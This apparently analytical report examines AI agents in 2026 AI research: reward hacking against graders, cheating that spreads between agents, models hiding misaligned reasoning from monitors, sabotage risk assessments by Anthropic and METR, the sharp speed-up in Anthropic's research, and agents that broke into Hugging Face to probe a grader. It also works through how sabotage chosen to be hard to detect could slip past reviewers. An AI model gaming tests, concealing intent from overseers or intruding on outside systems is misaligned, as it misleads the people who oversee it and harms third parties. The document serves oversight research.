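The agents that left clues to race in the clinical notes did so by mistake and were not hiding it. An agent that cheats or commits sabotage may have a reason to hide what it does, and can choose acts that it expects reviewers to miss. The best judge in AutoResearchEval found about 80% of the failures that experts had marked in agents' ordinary work, but it might find a much smaller share of deliberate ones.

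An agent can usually reward hack without hiding much, because it only has to get past a scoring program. It often leaves the trick in its code, and researchers have caught many cases. The evidence on sabotage is mostly tests, arguments and the absence of known cases.

### Cheating for a score

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that rewrites the low-level programs AI models run on Nvidia chips. Sakana said the system made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders who ran the published programs soon found that some of the gains were not real, and traced them to a flaw in the evaluation that let the system score well without doing the full calculation. Sakana acknowledged the problem.

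This failure quickly became a warning because Sakana had published the programs, anyone with the right chip could repeat the timings, and a hundredfold gain on well-studied code was hard to believe. If a company kept such programs to itself and reported a gain of 5%, outsiders would have nothing to test and little reason to be suspicious.

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors, where agents closed 97% of the gap, the agents gamed a scoring system that the designers had worked hard to protect. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how they did it. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, were supposed to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often correct, so they didn't need the weak model. On a coding set, they ran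 the programs to see which ones worked. They also trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever scored best by chance, and they worked out some of the hidden test answers from small changes in their score.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting how often the agents could submit results helped only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Testing the methods on less familiar problems from the same field did not help either, because in mathematics and coding the shortcuts also worked on those problems.

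The 97% figure comes from a different dataset, about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues chose it because it was harder to game. They then tried two of the agents' methods on the mathematics and coding sets. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. A third trial, with a production model, raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they set this trial up badly and that the idea may still work.

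People recognised these tricks as cheating once they saw them. But the researchers hadn't predicted any of them, so they can't be sure they found them all.

### Cheating that spreads

Companies now run thousands of agents that read and build on one another's work, so one agent can copy another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to test how easily this happens, with 20,111 agents in total, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

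Every agent received a programming problem in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. It cheated if it wrote code to give the wrong answer the test required.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

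Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because teams in which nobody had cheated may have had problems where cheating was harder. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

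Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed each agent the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread.

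Cheating that spreads is more likely to turn up in a random sample of runs. But if the first cheat got past the reviewers because of a blind spot, its copies will probably get past them too.

Agents can also warn others about cheating or report it themselves. In one experiment, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a chat message about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 when there were two such messages. The warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After reading it, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents may be less helpful outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*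 says there is no evidence so far that any agent in the Hugging Face break-in tried to report or stop the others.

Most of Vaid's experiments used one model, all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a company's own agents would start cheating. Opus 5.5's good record may not extend to other Claude models, since Vaid cites another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

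Developers can train a model not to cheat, but the training may teach it to hide cheating instead. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure went on cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention. The developer would then see fewer incidents, which would look like progress.

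### What Anthropic and METR concluded about sabotage

A model that learns to hide cheating might also be able to hide sabotage. Anthropic has published several assessments of that risk, and METR has reviewed them.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this might happen, including sabotage of safety research and corruption of later models' training data. It based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 on claims that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

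In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned some of the report's reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned not to write down misaligned reasoning, in which case a monitor that read the model's reasoning would find little. Anthropic had trained the model against the reward hacks it caught, which METR considered one of the most concrete ways a model could become misaligned and good at hiding it.

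An outside reviewer can prompt a company to recheck its claims. During the review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also gave little weight to practice audits, in which people and AI systems found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. That misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was little evidence that auditors would find something rare or subtle.

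In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed, but METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. METR also pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice its predecessor's rate, though METR says the comparison was not rigorous.

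To judge whether Opus 4.6 was capable enough to do serious damage, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the end, none of them thought that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had originally called this likely or already possible and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR did not know how much the follow-up had pressured them. It recommended tests that could establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and wanted Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

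Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a stronger unreleased model that staff use heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

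The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends more on the models being trustworthy than on catching an untrustworthy one. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If a model did, the company claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. It also says it could be wrong because models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow.

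METR had less information for its review of this part of the report than for its earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

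The higher rating gives some support to people who expect useful warnings, because visible misbehaviour made a developer more concerned about hidden misbehaviour. The reviews of 2025 and early 2026 are less reassuring. In both, METR doubted several of Anthropic's arguments but accepted its conclusion, partly because the models still had limited abilities. That reason will weaken as models improve.

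### What silence proves

Anthropic's case also depends on not having found a model engaged in sabotage, and METR gave this kind of evidence some weight. It said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is stronger the more likely people were to notice a problem.

Suppose a model commits five independent acts of sabotage, and reviewers have a 50% chance of detecting each one. The chance that they detect none is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so if they find nothing, there were probably no such acts. If the model instead attempts only acts that reviewers have a 5% chance of detecting, the chance that all five go undetected is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

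A reviewer might start out thinking that five acts of sabotage and none are equally likely. After finding nothing, the reviewer should put the chance of sabotage at about 3% if the acts would have been easy to detect, but at about 44% if they would have been hard to detect.

To stay hidden in this way, a model has to know which acts reviewers will miss. Early models may often guess wrong, so by Christiano's argument, clumsy attempts should come before skilled ones. The chance of being caught at least once also grows with the number of acts. For fourteen independent acts, each with a 5% chance of detection, it is about 51%.

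In artificial scenarios, monitors have caught most but not all misbehaviour, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). But a capable saboteur would look for acts that nobody had thought of, which such scenarios can't include. The evidence about Anthropic's monitoring is better, because a METR researcher spent weeks testing it from inside the company. METR (2026) concluded that the monitoring would be very hard for current models to disable or fool.

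Current models also seem to be poor at covering up what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which made them much easier to notice. But people are more likely to discover incidents that leave evidence, so the known incidents were likely to be of that kind.

One incident involving Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for months even though the model had little reason to hide it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts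 contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

By the time METR was reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident, an early version of the same model had already broken into a real system in a private test. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but it covered only part of what the model had done. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

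Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is much more informative than the earlier silence, because the search covered far more material and was demonstrably able to find this kind of incident.

A search for sabotaged research would be harder. When a model reaches the internet, it leaves addresses in its transcript that a program can look for, but an unfair comparison in an experiment leaves nothing so distinctive. There is also no agreed way to predict whether a model would attempt sabotage. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. In its 2025 review, METR recommended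 checking monitors against already identified incidents and against models deliberately trained to misbehave. These checks would let a company estimate its detection rate, but only for the kinds of sabotage it had thought to include.

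## How fast quality improves, and who notices

A company that measures the share of flaws its reviewers catch in one generation of agents' work can't assume the same rate for the next, because newer agents make different errors and produce more work to check. The faster agents improve, the sooner any finding about them goes out of date. Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge how fast agents were improving from released models and whatever the companies chose to publish.

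### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, gave outsiders a closer look, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that member's work.

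METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, singles out the records of when each model became available to most employees as especially useful. Someone who watches only public launches will miss an unreleased model that is already helping to build its successor.

The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

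The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

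Most of METR's team, but not all, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The redacted evidence also influenced METR's judgment, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Publishing this evidence might not settle the question, but it would let other people try to interpret it.

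Outsiders would have struggled to find the acceleration on their own. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training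 without human help, although staff described "signs of life".

The assessment covers the speed of progress much better than the safety work that has to keep up with it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The result would have helped test Lermen's forecast that automation will favour capabilities research.

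### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the two things that make a model more capable, training compute and better methods. Better methods act as "compute multipliers" because they get more out of the same computing power. Since the two multiply, their growth rates add. Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *m* the growth rate that comes from better methods. If total growth doubles from *c* + *m* to 2(*c* + *m*) while compute grows as before, methods must contribute *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. Methods must therefore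 improve three times as fast if they used to contribute as much as compute, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute twice as much. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so more labour alone won't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and uses a simple version of the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard one in economics, where the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

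Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in hiring and computing power roughly made up for this. When progress doubles in speed, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the labour needed is about ten times the old amount, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

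A tenfold gain in labour, as she means it, is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes. That is a larger gain than giving each of them nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much valuable work done as one person.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence.

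The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour is weighted at 70% and compute at 30%, speeding up discovery two- to threefold takes only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With the weights reversed, it takes about 10 to 39 times as much labour.

The form of the equation matters even more for what happens next. Under Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and colleagues use, a company that cannot speed up half of its work can never go more than twice as fast overall. Cotra's formula has no such limit, because extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, though it takes more and more labour to do so. The same doubling could therefore mean that Anthropic is close to the limit of what automation can achieve, or that it is still near the beginning. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck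 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most to this dispute.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, much more important than the Hugging Face attack, even though no system failed.

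### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic had already committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Because expected progress counts, the company can meet the threshold before the doubling happens.

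METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on the subject before the July version took effect. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this. METR considered the staff survey too small and objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions and limited the choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

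METR also raised the more basic objection that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had also relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

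In August, Anthropic published a new risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa quotes the public wording, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and compares it with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

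Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the company meant 1.97 or 1.2.

Anthropic changed its position twice in early November, in amendments to its share-offering prospectus. On November 2 it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had not determined that any current model had passed it and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

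Three days later, METR published its assessment along with its review of the August report. The review found that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

On November 10 Anthropic amended the prospectus again, this time saying it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

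If METR is right about July, the public learned almost four months late that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The delay need not have involved bad faith, since nobody could have measured exactly when the speed-up passed 2. METR's own analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A developer that waits for a clear reading will probably announce the crossing too late, while one that acts on an estimate of 1.5 will sometimes raise a false alarm.

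People who expect useful warnings can take some encouragement from these events. METR, an outside evaluator, questioned Anthropic's reassuring public wording, and five days later Anthropic declared the threshold crossed. METR's publication may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had already begun to revise its prospectus. The disclosure also depended on unusual circumstances. Anthropic had voluntarily given METR access, and it was preparing to sell shares, which requires a company to tell investors about its risks. A developer without outside evaluators or a share offering could have kept the same finding private for longer.

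### Forecasters caught out

Even people who follow AI progress closely had expected less acceleration. The AI Futures Project had found progress running behind its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July preliminary data had raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly.

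Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. This matches the public figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The acceleration put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%.

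METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because AI companies had been saying openly that their research was accelerating. About six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Outsiders had some reason to be cautious about a company's claims about itself, but in this case their caution made them slow to recognize the acceleration.

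The November update reports that all its contributors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The contributors used several methods to estimate when it would arrive. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

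| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Research ability keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, limited to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. If Anthropic's acceleration is partly an artefact of how the index works, several of the dates will move later together. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and had not established why their earlier model had failed. If the true ratio is closer to 1.1, the August forecast may prove more accurate than the November one.

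Within three months, forecasters shortened their estimate of the time left by a year or more. In August, a government might have thought it reasonably cautious to plan on having safeguards ready by the end of 2028. By mid-November, the same forecasters would have told it that those safeguards would probably come too late.

### Higher scores and harder tests

On November 20 METR published its own update on public models, in which Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

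METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its 2026 revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The post *METR Time Horizons* describes the resulting growth as about tenfold a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months (12 ÷ log₂10). The post also predicts that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, takes up a sizable share of computing costs.

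Testing models on longer tasks is expensive. To compare a model with people on a month-long project, researchers must either pay people to spend a month on it or estimate how long they would take. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a model's time horizon grows from one working day to twenty in about sixteen months. By then a team would need many month-long tasks to measure it well. The tests in Anthropic's index have a related problem, which METR calls saturation. When models already answer nearly everything correctly, a better model can't score much higher.

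Research judgment is even harder to measure, because experts have to read the work. METR's staff read the models' evaluations and found none of them useful, and the graders in the shadow evaluations also had to read the work. Kapoor and colleagues expect poor judgment to hold back automated AI research. People might notice an improvement in agents' judgment later than a rise in test scores.

### Fewer flaws per result, but more flaws missed

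The number of undetected errors can rise even as research gets better. In an invented example, a company's agents produce 100 results a month, 20% of them flawed, and reviewers catch half of the flaws. Later the agents produce 1,600 results a month and only 5% are flawed, but reviewers catch just a quarter of the flaws, because the remaining ones are subtler and there is much more to read. Undetected flaws have then risen from 10 a month to 60.

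| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Results per month | 100 | 1,600 |
| Flawed results | 20 | 80 |
| Flaws caught | 10 | 20 |
| Flaws missed | 10 | 60 |

The quality of the work has improved fourfold, and anyone who relies on a single result is less likely to be relying on a flawed one. At first, about 11% of the results that passed review were flawed (10 of 90), and now fewer than 4% are (60 of 1,580). But the company now accepts six times as many flawed results each month, because it accepts so many more results. If it builds one in every ten accepted results into its next model, a month's work adds about six hidden flaws to the model, up from one.

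The company's managers could easily misread its records. If they count the flaws caught, they will see the number double and may think the agents are getting worse. But reviewers now find a flaw in 1.25% of results, down from 10%, which looks like an eightfold improvement. Neither measure includes the missed flaws, which have risen from 10 to 60.

To estimate how many flaws reviewers miss, the company has to know its detection rate, which it could measure by planting errors. If reviewers catch 25% of the planted errors and 20 real flaws, there are probably about 80 real flaws in total (20 ÷ 0.25). This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

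If reviewers still caught half of the flaws, they would miss 40 a month. To keep that number at 10, they would need to catch 87.5%. Slower growth in output would also reduce the number missed. At 400 results a month, with the later flaw and detection rates, reviewers would miss 15 flaws. A company could also refuse to build on a result until someone had reproduced it, which would limit how many hidden flaws reached the next model even if the agents kept producing results at full speed.

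The example partly supports the view that warnings will be useful, since reviewers catch 20 flaws a month instead of 10 and have more chances to discover something important. But if the same team has half as long to investigate each flaw, it may not be able to do so properly, and may correct individual results without ever finding their common cause.

### The cost of a delay

A two-month delay between discovering a problem and telling outsiders can matter more than it used to. If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months. The table compares METR's older estimate with the faster one.

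| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

Suppose a company discovers a problem in agents that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. If it tells outsiders two months later, the newest agents can manage tasks of nearly twelve hours, and much of what people learn from the incident will probably still apply. If it waits eighteen months, the newest agents can manage tasks of 256 hours, more than six working weeks, and may work with far less supervision.

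Ordinary reviews already take long enough for models to improve substantially in the meantime. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report came in May, and its review of the July 15 models came in November. During each delay of three to four months, time horizons would have roughly doubled at the faster rate. By the time a careful reviewer reaches the right conclusion about a company's models, the company may no longer use them for its most important work.

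A 32-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 32-fold increase in danger, and some older findings remain useful. A report that agents hide failed runs is a reason to check newer agents for the same behavior, though the rate may have changed. It is also hard to predict from time horizons when AI could replace researchers. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

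A company can shorten these delays by investigating continuously instead of waiting to write a periodic report. The delays also matter less if the company holds back a new model while staff investigate a problem in the one it is still using, because the investigation stays relevant for longer. Competition makes holding back a model difficult, especially if only one company does it.

### Which measurements could settle the dispute

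The two sides make different predictions about what will happen as Anthropic hands more work to Claude, though more data may not settle every disagreement about automated AI research.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. If human judgment and scarce chips limit progress, that share could double while the company's models kept gaining about 29 AECI points a year. If the gains compound, the annual increase should grow along with the share. The forecasts in the November update already depend on comparing the speed-up at different times. Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November. When they also assumed a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, their full model predicted that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive later, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than the growth the model usually produced. Another measurement in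 the spring of 2027 would help show whether the speed-up was still increasing.

A measurement is useful as a warning only if it is a leading indicator, meaning it changes before the full effects appear. The number of published papers and the abilities of released models reflect what happened inside a company some time ago. In May METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. Anthropic already tracks one, the speed of its internal models, but that doesn't measure whether reviewers are keeping up. A company could show this by regularly publishing how many agent results it uses, what share of them someone reproduces, and what share of planted errors are caught.

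People could dispute even a clear trend. If AECI scores level off next year, those who expect bottlenecks may see confirmation, while others may reply that the tests have too few difficult questions left to show further progress. Both sides would be more likely to learn from the result if they agreed beforehand on harder tests and on how large a change in pace would count against their view.

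## What happened when failures became public in 2026

Between July and October 2026, the public learned of three cases in which AI agents acted without authorisation on other people's websites and servers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took over a German wiki, and an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police website. All three were misconduct during testing and use, and none involved a research finding that turned out to be false. But each left a dated record of who noticed, whom they told and what changed, so the cases help show whether news of visible failures reaches people who can act.

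### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

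Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the grader would also check how they had reached those answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check how they had reached their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

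Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. The people in charge of that repair didn't know agents had been using the service to talk to one another. By July 8 the agents had a new board, and by July 11 they had broken into Hugging Face.

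Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It suspected an AI agent but did not yet know whose, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI's staff found the agents' activity after an alert on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI apparently hadn't known about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it.

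OpenAI also had an AI monitor that read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but the company was not using it in these evaluations. Staff later ran the current version on the agents' records and found it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. People who expect visible failures can fairly say that this one was visible, but it went uncorrected because those who saw the early signs and those who could stop the evaluation did not put the evidence together.

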